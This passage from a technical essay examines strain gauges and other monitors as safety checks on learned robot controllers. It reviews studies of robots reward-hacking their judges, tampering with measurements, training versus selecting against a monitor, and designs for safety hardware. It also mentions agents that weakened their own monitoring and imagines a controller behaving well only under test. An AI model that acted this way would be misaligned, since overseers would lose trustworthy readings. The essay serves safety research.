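The two gauges also underestimate a push that lands between them. If the robot pushes with 2,000 newtons at 0.1 metres, the root gauge still reads 200 newton-metres, the second reads zero and the calculated shear is only 800 newtons. Detecting sideways pushes and twisting requires gauges that point in other directions. A six-axis sensor at the root measures every force and moment there, but it misses two equal forces that squeeze the beam from opposite sides near its tip, because they cancel out at the root. (Sparse observability concerns a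 similar blindness, but here every sensor reads correctly.) An engineer can at least list the loads that could break the part and check that each one changes some reading by more than the noise.

*Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to a legged robot that pushes things with one foot. The designers penalised both contact and contact force, because a penalty on force alone might let the robot nudge obstacles aside gently, and a penalty on contact alone might let it give them one short, hard shove. The penalties covered the whole body so that the robot would not learn to push obstacles with its hips. The paper presents these as behaviours the robot could learn, so the penalties were precautions and not necessarily responses to things it had done.

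### Sensor readings as training targets

Robot researchers already include force and touch readings in the training objective, usually for good reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025), a simulated arm learned to push an object to a target. Without force or touch sensing, it sometimes moved the object there by shoving it very hard or rolling it. Adding both readings to the reward, with a 50-newton force threshold, made both behaviors much rarer.

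*DexSkin* (2025) does something similar on a real robot that handles berries. Each element of the robot's artificial skin adds a penalty equal to how far its reading exceeds a threshold. In *OmniTacTune* (2026), crossing a tactile safety threshold gives the robot a large negative reward and resets it, so the robot also learns from each crossing.

A robot that has learned to be gentle is better than one that a monitor keeps stopping. But after a controller has made thousands of attempts in training to keep a sensor reading low, a monitor that uses the same reading becomes less informative.

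The choice of what to measure can also accidentally leave harmful behaviour unchecked. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate a robot's progress from touch sensors on its fingers, and used the estimate as a reward. On a real robot, success at picking up a cube rose from 37 to 97 per cent. To help the reward carry over to new objects, *TaRL* divided all the touch readings in a sequence by the largest one, which removes the absolute force. A grip twice as hard with the same pattern would therefore earn the same touch reward. *TaRL* did not measure grip force, so there is no evidence that the robot squeezed too hard, but the touch reward would not have discouraged it.

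### Robots that learned to satisfy the measurement

In the classic example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on a reward learned from people's comparisons of pairs of short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to the scene.

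Robots can still learn to exploit a better judge. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a video model's estimate of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge, training mostly failed because the robots found behaviour that scored highly without completing the task. With the paper's own model as the judge, robots succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5. When training with that model failed, its rewards were usually too weak to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues still say that physical robots need outside constraints and monitoring.

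*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful evidence. It further trained a controller that opened the middle drawer of a cabinet 17 per cent of the time, using scores from Robometer, a model that scores robots' performance from camera images. It measured the true outcome from simulator data that Robometer never received. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the true outcome instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, a rise within the margin of error.

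The effect also appeared on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before the extra training to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 10 per cent after training on the true outcome.

The success rate looked good, and so did Robometer's overall accuracy. Given one success and one failure by the original controller, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer opening, it did so only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Most failures hardly moved any drawer and were easy to recognise, so the average hid this weakness. A gauge that catches 95 per cent of overloads in a test could have the same flaw if the 5 per cent it misses are all pushes close to the root.

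Luo and colleagues also show that engineers can predict some of this exploitation before training, because a bad outcome tends to become more common if it scores higher than the behaviour it would replace. On a second task, stacking cubes, they used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two. An engineer could apply the same rule to a gauge by having the untrained controller load a test beam in many ways and looking for harmful loads that score well.

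All these rewards were based on camera images, which a model can misinterpret. A working strain gauge measures strain correctly, but it gives only a single number, which leaves far more of the machine unmeasured than a picture does.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the case of a load sensor. A simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for moving forward, but its motion sensor was made to misread when the total contact force exceeded 400 and the speed exceeded 3.5 (in the simulator's units), which added a bonus of ten times the contact force to the reward. An ordinary learning algorithm pursued the bonus, and over ten runs it performed worse on the real task than one trained without the fault. Random movement rarely triggered the fault, so a short test with random commands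 would probably have missed it.

The researchers planted that fault, so the experiment shows that training can exploit such a fault but not how often real sensors have one. An unplanned result came from a comparison in which they trained the robot on a fixed model of the reward, learned from early data. In one of the ten runs, the controller came to exploit errors in that model, and the predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while the robot's true performance collapsed.

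### The sensor problem in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Eliciting Latent Knowledge is a research problem posed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation. The usual illustration is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. The system has learned to predict what the sensors will report after any plan is carried out, and its operators choose plans whose predicted readings look good. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that the predicted readings may look good because the diamond is safe, or because somebody has tampered with the sensors to make it look safe. The operators can't tell from the readings which is true.

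But a system that correctly predicts a faked reading may well have represented how the fake works. In that case, the problem is to extract information that the operators lack. In the beam example, the controller's network might contain a good estimate of where the force lands, even though the gauge reading doesn't indicate it.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this into tests for language models. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to give the illusion of a good result. One of its four datasets consists of short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a software vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. In a fake positive, all three indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone, perhaps because the program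 left a rock of equal hardness and rewrote the other two checks.

A detector could learn from 5,000 simple vault programs in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 harder ones, a tenth of which were unlabelled fake positives. It had to score real positives above fake ones. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. On a dataset for judging whether computer code was correct, no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and a detector trained that way.

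One of the better techniques was to train on cases in which the measurements disagreed, because a failed attempt at tampering often falsifies some measurements but not others. Engineers could likewise record small disagreements between gauges, even when no gauge trips. However, Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the datasets by hand, so no AI system had learned it.

Detection has since improved on related problems. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how well a model's behaviour on a new input can be traced to trusted data. In language models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour, the method rated a triggered input as more anomalous than a normal one at least 98 per cent of the time. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) is closer to engineering. It addresses whether an odd reading comes from a measurement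 error or a real change in the system, and gives conditions under which it is possible to determine from data how often each occurs. Neither paper provides evidence about a controller that has trained against a load sensor.

### Training on the reading, selecting with it or withholding it

An engineer can put the gauge's reading in the training objective, use it only to choose among finished controllers, or use it only as a trip in service. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, gives a worked example about AI systems in general that helps compare these three uses.

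Suppose that 90 of every 100 controllers are unsafe, and that the gauge passes nine of the ten safe ones and nine of the 90 unsafe ones. A controller picked at random from the 18 that pass has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If the engineer instead trains every controller until it passes, and a tiny change is enough to make the failing unsafe ones pass while they remain unsafe, the chance stays at the original 10 per cent.

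The post compares only training and selection, but its numbers also show the effect of withholding if we assume that the gauge responds to a controller the same way in service as in testing.

| Use of the reading | Chance that the controller is unsafe | Chance that it is unsafe and never trips the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| In the training objective | 90% | 90% |
| Only to select controllers | 50% | 50% |
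| Withheld until service | 90% | 9% |

Selecting controllers with the gauge makes the controller safer, but the gauge can't then catch the remaining failures in service, because all nine unsafe controllers that passed have faults it can't detect. If the gauge is withheld from selection, it can still catch nine in ten unsafe controllers, but many more of them enter service, and safety then depends on the fallback.

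It may be better to select controllers with one sensor and reserve a second for checking them. If the second sensor also catches nine unsafe controllers in ten, and its misses are unrelated to the first sensor's, the chance of an unsafe controller that never trips either sensor falls to 5 per cent. For the beam, the engineer might select on bending and reserve a shear measurement for the check.

The first row is too pessimistic for many machines. It rests on the assumption that avoiding the gauge is always easier than becoming safe, but the force-sensing experiments suggest that a penalty often makes robots gentler. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are better used in training and others kept out of it, and that what designers leave out determines how well they can still measure the result.

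The advantage of selection also has limits. If 1 per cent of controllers are safe, and a safe one is twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, only about 2 per cent of those that pass are safe. An engineer who uses each round of scores to decide what to try next is also no longer picking at random, so the process starts to resemble training.

### How a withheld sensor leaks

Critics of withholding the gauge from training reply that it can't last, because designers learn something from each trip. If the designers replace each controller that trips and keep the first one that doesn't, they will end up choosing from the same 18 controllers as before, half of them unsafe. Redesigning this way selects controllers by the gauge, even though the gauge never appears in the training code.

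If the gauge stops tripping after the controller is redesigned, the new controller may be safer, or it may be unsafe in ways the gauge misses. The gauge alone can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a miss rate measured on the old controller. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, makes a similar point about calibrated error margins, which can stop holding once a controller has trained against the score.

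The reading can influence what the controller learns in two other ways. If engineers train the controller in a simulator that penalises the bending moment at the root, they are in effect training it on the gauge's reading. If the controller keeps learning in service, it will learn to avoid trips even if it never receives the reading, because each trip interrupts the task and reduces its reward.

Designers can slow these leaks by freezing the controller before installing it, telling the design team only that a trip occurred instead of sharing the full load trace, and testing each redesign with sensors whose readings did not inform it. But after a serious trip, the people investigating and fixing the fault need the load data. It makes more sense to assume that a withheld gauge becomes less independent each time its data is used, and to add a new measurement after a few redesigns.

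Wan and colleagues group monitors that can block an action with training rewards, because the controller's behaviour may come from a search for inputs they score wrongly. That seems too pessimistic for a gauge that has never influenced the controller, but about right for one that has influenced it through ten redesigns.

### Accident and deception

The robots described here could have learned their behaviours without any notion of a sensor. Training strengthened whichever behaviours scored well, including some that scored well for the wrong reason. There is good evidence of this accidental exploitation in simulation and, from the drawer experiment, on a real arm. In both cases the reward came from a camera or a deliberately faulty sensor. There appears to be no published case of a controller learning to overload a real structure in a direction its strain gauges couldn't register.

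Deliberate deception would require the controller to represent the monitor and choose actions for their effect on it, for example by loading the beam gently during tests and heavily afterwards. There seems to be no evidence that controllers of physical systems have done this. A small network that turns airspeed and roll rate into an aileron angle probably couldn't. A large general-purpose model directing a robot might be able to, and some AI agents that work with software have weakened their own monitoring.

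Which defences work depends on whether the controller exploits the sensors by accident or deceives them deliberately. Accidental exploitation relies on gaps in the sensors used to train the controller, so a gauge in a new place has a good chance of exposing it. A deceptive controller might guess that such a gauge exists and behave well until the load matters. Withholding the gauge's reading from the controller would still help, but a clean test record would be much weaker evidence that the controller is safe.

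### An experiment to settle it

According to Wan and colleagues, roboticists have hardly studied how far a controller can be optimised against a learned judge before higher scores stop meaning better performance on the task. For load sensors, this could be tested by training a robot arm to press parts into a cheap, replaceable beam with one bending gauge at its root. A second set of sensors would record enough data to work out the shear and every other load that could break the beam. Nobody involved in training would have access to that record until the end.

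The researchers would train many controllers on the same task, with the same amount of computing but different random starts, and divide them into three groups. They would use the gauge's reading as part of the reward in the first group, to choose which controllers to keep in the second, and not at all in the third. They would also have to keep the simulator's version of the reading out of the third group. Then they would run all the controllers with a trip connected to the gauge, and count how many of the controllers that overloaded the beam never set off the trip. About 20 overloading controllers in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

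Wan and colleagues propose a ratio that would suit the first group:

improvement according to the withheld sensors / improvement according to the training sensor

If training lowers the gauge's reading by 40 per cent of its limit and the true worst load by 40 per cent of its own limit, the ratio of the second drop to the first is 1, and the robot has become gentler. A ratio near zero means the robot has mostly learned to lower the reading rather than the load, and a negative ratio means the true load rose while the reading fell.

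The third group would go through ten rounds of redesign, in which the engineers learned only which controllers had tripped. If the miss rate stayed near its starting value, withholding would be worthwhile even on machines that engineers often revise. If it rose to the second group's level within two or three rounds, engineers would need a new sensor for nearly every revision. Repeating the experiment with the second gauge, 0.25 metres from the root, would show whether closing one gap makes the controllers safer or just moves the overload to another part of the beam.

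## Separate safety hardware or a protected part of the same computer

Designers disagree about where to put the logic that checks a gauge's reading and stops the machine. One design uses a separate safety controller with its own sensors and its own switch in the motors' power supply. The other runs the safety software on the same computer as the learned controller, but in an isolated part of it. Safety standards allow both, but they make the second harder to justify.

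### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function that works continuously can have at most one dangerous failure per million hours at SIL 2, and one per ten million hours at SIL 3.

The standard doesn't require a separate computer. If ordinary functions share hardware with a safety function, the designer has to either develop all of them to the safety function's level or show that a failure in the ordinary ones can't cause a dangerous failure in the safety function. Nobody knows how to develop a large neural network to SIL 3, so with a learned controller the designer has to take the second approach. If the controller and the safety function run on the same processor, the designer has to show that the controller can't overwrite the safety function's memory or use so much processing time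 that the safety function misses a deadline.

When redundant channels share a single chip, IEC 61508 also limits the beta factor, the share of failures that affect both channels, to 25 per cent. A well-designed chip may do much better, but the limit is five times the highest value that exida gives for programmable electronics in general. Under another rule, designers can't claim that the ordinary controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours unless they build it to the standard, however well it does in tests.

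IEC 61511, which covers process plants such as refineries, is stricter about sensors. If a device's failure would both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, a plant may use the device for both control and safety only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. An aileron gauge that feeds the control law and also triggers the cut-off would need such an analysis.

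ISO 13849 rates the safety parts of machines at performance levels from a to e. Level d, the usual one for robots, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Robot makers generally combine it with two channels, so that no single fault disables the safety function. They also score the design's protection against common-cause failures on a checklist, and it needs 65 out of 100 points to pass. Using different technologies in the two channels is worth 20 points, so a design can pass with the same technology in both.

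ISO 10218 applies such levels to particular functions of industrial robots, such as the emergency stop and limits on speed and force. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*, the 2025 edition thoroughly revised the 2011 edition and added cybersecurity. SGS, a testing company, checked one maker's robots against the new edition, including their access control and software updates. Both also matter for separate safety controllers, because the Triton attackers got into such controllers over a network.

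ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers runtime assurance, which it presents as an alternative or an addition to proving the controller safe in advance. The monitor and the other parts must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets, so the need for a separate processor probably depends on how bad the worst outcome would be.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to be the strictest regulator of all. Under its 1993 policy, as the NRC summarises it, a plant needed a diverse means of protection wherever a common-mode failure could disable a safety function. The industry's trade body, NEI, objected in *Digital Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (2022) that this policy assumed the failure would happen and accepted only diversity as a remedy. In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners approved a more flexible policy.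 A plant now needs the diverse means only if the failure would add significantly to risk and the applicant can't show that other measures are adequate.

In its revised staff guidance, *Final Revision to Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC still expects the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. These displays and controls don't have to be hardwired, and an applicant can propose an equally safe alternative.

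These rules require evidence that shared causes of failure are rare enough for the risk involved, but none of them requires strict statistical independence. A designer who shares more parts needs more evidence.

### Standards still in draft

Existing standards don't fully cover robots that balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't address industrial workplaces.

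ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026, and the committee was still reviewing it in September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. ISO's member countries must then vote on it. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the US trade association A3, gives May 2028 as the target for publication. At least one humanoid for use near people should be generally available before then.

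Guidance on AI in safety systems is also incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people, and using a conventional safety function, such as a strain gauge with a relay, to guard equipment that AI controls. ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. Comments on the draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

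### Joint torque sensing in collaborative robots

Collaborative arms, which work next to people without a fence, are the most common machines that use load measurements as a safety check. Some, such as KUKA's LBR iiwa, have a torque sensor in every joint. Others, including most of Universal Robots' arms, estimate force from motor current and joint position.

The safety software has to separate a person's push from the torque that the arm's own weight and movement produce. It computes

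τ_ext = τ_measured − τ_model(q, q̇, q̈)

where q is the joint angle, and q̇ and q̈ are the joint's speed and acceleration. If the external torque τ_ext exceeds a limit, the arm stops. This is a residual test, but it predicts the torque from the arm's measured movement instead of from the command. A corrupted command therefore can't shift the prediction unless the arm really moves differently, and then the prediction is still right.

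The model also needs the weight of whatever the arm is carrying. Suppose an operator forgets to enter the weight of a 5-kilogram part, and the arm lowers the part onto somebody's hand. The part pulls the gripper down with about 49 newtons, and the hand pushes up against the part. When the hand is supporting all 49 newtons, the two forces cancel and the calculated external torque is zero. The alarm sounds only when the force on the hand exceeds 49 newtons by the normal threshold.

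To reach performance level d with two channels, makers typically duplicate the measurement, for example with two sets of strain gauges on one torque sensor. Two processors compare the readings, and either can stop the arm. This protects well against a broken gauge or a failed chip, but not against the forgotten part, because both processors use the same wrong weight.

Force limits depend on which part of the body the robot might touch. The specification ISO/TS 15066, which became part of ISO 10218 in 2025, allows 140 newtons on a trapped hand and twice that in a brief impact. The sensitivity of collision detection is often adjustable. SGS lists five levels for DOBOT's arms, along with an optional skin that senses objects within 15 centimetres.

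The arm can stop in three ways. In a category 0 stop, the safety controller cuts the power at once, and the brakes, which need power to stay open, spring shut. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, the arm halts with its motors still powered. Locking the brakes is usually the safest response on a fixed arm, but it can keep a hand trapped under the gripper, so some arms go slack or back away slightly after a collision.

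All of this works below the program that decides where the arm should go, so a neural network can command the arm without any change to the safety functions. This is good evidence that separate checks are practical for learned controllers, at least on a slow machine that can safely stop wherever it is.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A humanoid can't stop that way. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres (a guess), the fall would release about 1,000 joules, roughly 200 times the kinetic energy of a 10-kilogram arm moving at one metre per second.

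Putting the safety controller outside the robot can introduce a new danger. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the third generation of Digit began with only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but when communication with the robot failed, the robot fell over.

The next version of Digit had an onboard safety controller that could step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that its safety functions met performance level d. Digit also gained a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even so, every Digit the company had deployed by then worked behind barriers.

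Digit's safety devices exchange messages over the robot's ordinary network, using a protocol called FailSafe over EtherCAT. The protocol adds a checksum and a time limit to each safety message, so the receiver can stop the robot if a message is damaged or late. A fault in the shared network should therefore cause an unnecessary stop rather than a missed one, and an unnecessary stop is nearly harmless on a fixed arm.

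The safety of a needless stop on a humanoid depends on the fallback. Suppose each robot stops needlessly once in 100 hours, and one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall (both figures are invented). Each robot then falls once in 100,000 hours on average, so a fleet of 500 working 20 hours a day would have a fall about every ten days.

During a category 1 stop, a controller still has to balance the robot. If it is the learned controller that just tripped the monitor, the stop may fail for the same reason. A simpler controller that only makes the robot sit down would be easier to test, but it would still need power, working motors and tilt sensors. Those sensors deserve as much attention as the gauge, because a humanoid with a bad tilt reading might tip itself over while trying to sit.

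Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told reporters that Digit 5 may move away, stand still or sit, depending on how it detects a person, instead of just switching off. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) writes in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an industrial robot halfway through a physical action can create its own risks. A robot that freezes while handing a heavy crate to another machine may drop it.

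Aircraft need a fallback that lasts much longer. A robot that has sat down can stay there until someone arrives, but a backup flight controller may have to fly for hours and then land, perhaps in the weather or with the damage that caused the main controller to fail. Cutting power to an aileron's actuator might also leave the aileron loose in the airflow or stuck at an angle, so the backup would have one fewer control surface.

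### NVIDIA's Halos

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics in June, which puts AI and safety functions on one computer module, the IGX Thor. Most of the module's processing power is for AI. NVIDIA says the chip also has a "safety island" that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs. In one configuration, a program called a hypervisor divides the rest of the computer into two virtual machines. One runs Linux for the AI, and the other runs QNX, an operating system long used in safety systems.

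Halos reports hardware errors to both the island and a separate safety microcontroller, so it is not purely a one-chip design. The island also has its own power and clocks, which address two of the shared causes of failure listed earlier for a gauge and a network. But the two virtual machines still share the hypervisor and much of the chip, so those shared parts need the most scrutiny.

NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning that a designer could use it in a SIL 3 safety function, but a robot containing it has not necessarily reached SIL 3. The company also counts more than 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip, but that number means little unless we know what share of dangerous faults they catch. At launch, the certification company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the hardware and software for readiness, and the software was in early access.

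Agility is using IGX Thor and Halos Core, the basic safety software, to detect people. Accounts of the rest of Digit 5's safety system differ slightly. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes a software-based safety control mechanism, while techAU describes a separate safety controller that triggers a response if someone gets too close. Both could be right, since safety controllers run software. If so, Digit 5 combines the two designs, because the AI computer detects people and separate hardware triggers the response.

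*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is also adding a check outside the robot, a handheld device from FORT Robotics that lets a supervisor stop it. The supervisor can use the device even if the robot hasn't detected a person nearby, but has to notice the danger in time.

### The argument for a shared computer

The best reason to put safety functions on the AI computer is that they can then use cameras. A torque sensor detects a person only on contact, which is late for a machine heavier than most people. Recognising somebody a few metres away takes far more processing power than a traditional safety controller has. Agility also has a commercial reason. Its business chief told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put walls around each of 150 robots.

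A shared computer saves the weight, cost and power of a second one, which matters on a robot whose battery lasts 90 minutes. It may also respond faster because the data doesn't have to travel between machines. How much this helps depends on the fallback. Machine-safety standards assume that people walk at about 1.6 metres per second, so a robot that stands still while it reacts needs a clear distance of at least

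1.6 × (detection time + stopping time)

If detection takes 0.2 seconds and sitting down takes 1.5 (invented figures), the distance is about 2.7 metres, and halving the detection time shortens it by only 16 centimetres, or 6 per cent. If the robot can instead freeze in 0.3 seconds, the distance is 0.8 metres and the same improvement shortens it by 20 per cent. For a robot that has to sit down, a faster way of sitting might therefore shorten the distance more than a faster computer would.

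### The argument for separate hardware

Defenders of separate hardware point out that the AI and the safety functions then don't share things like memory, a hypervisor or cooling. A simple controller with a torque limit is also small enough for an assessor to examine completely, and it doesn't change when the AI does. Developers may update a robot's AI software every few weeks. On a shared computer, somebody has to check after each update that the new software can't slow down or corrupt the safety functions.

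Even with no hardware, I/O or timing fault, a vision network can fail to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet. The safety island can detect a crashed or late program, but it is presumably too small to run a large vision network and check the result. Moving the same network to a second computer wouldn't help either. A different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, might still detect the person, as might cameras mounted on the walls, which NVIDIA also offers as part of Halos.

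Agility acknowledges that AI in a safety function needs different evidence. It wants to measure how often its models fail and why, and to keep monitoring them after deployment in case their performance drifts. These are sensible aims, but not yet results.

A torque limit on separate hardware would complement the cameras well, because it can reduce the harm if they miss someone.

### Tests that could decide between them

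Researchers could build both designs on the same model of robot, give them the same learned controller, and cause the same faults in each. They might lower the supply voltage, stop a clock, overheat the chip, flip bits in memory, overload the memory with AI work, or install a faulty update. Someone with full control of the Linux side should also try to alter the safety functions.

For each fault, the researchers would record whether the safety function still worked, how late it responded and whether the robot fell. The most useful figure would be the share of faults in the AI system that also disabled the safety function. If 300 varied faults caused no such failure, that share would probably be below 1 per cent for faults of those kinds. If the shared computer did as well as the separate one, there would be little reason to carry a second. If the shared computer failed mainly from heat or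 low voltage, a small controller with its own power supply might be enough.

The fallback needs its own test. Gill-Lakhowal recommends choosing random moments to withdraw a robot's permission to act, comparing what the robot does with the approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. For a humanoid, those moments should include the middle of a step while it carries a full load. The detector also needs a test with people in awkward positions, and sensors that it doesn't use should provide the data for scoring it.

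Field data will take longer to show that the safety functions fail as rarely as performance level d requires, which is at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if the safety functions never failed dangerously in that time, this would show only that they do so less than about once in 22,000 hours. Showing the required rate from experience alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 300 days for a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day.

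The 65,000 hours also came from robots working behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about detecting people. Operators would need a separate sensor to record the times when a person came too close and the robot didn't react. Research may not fill this gap soon. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.
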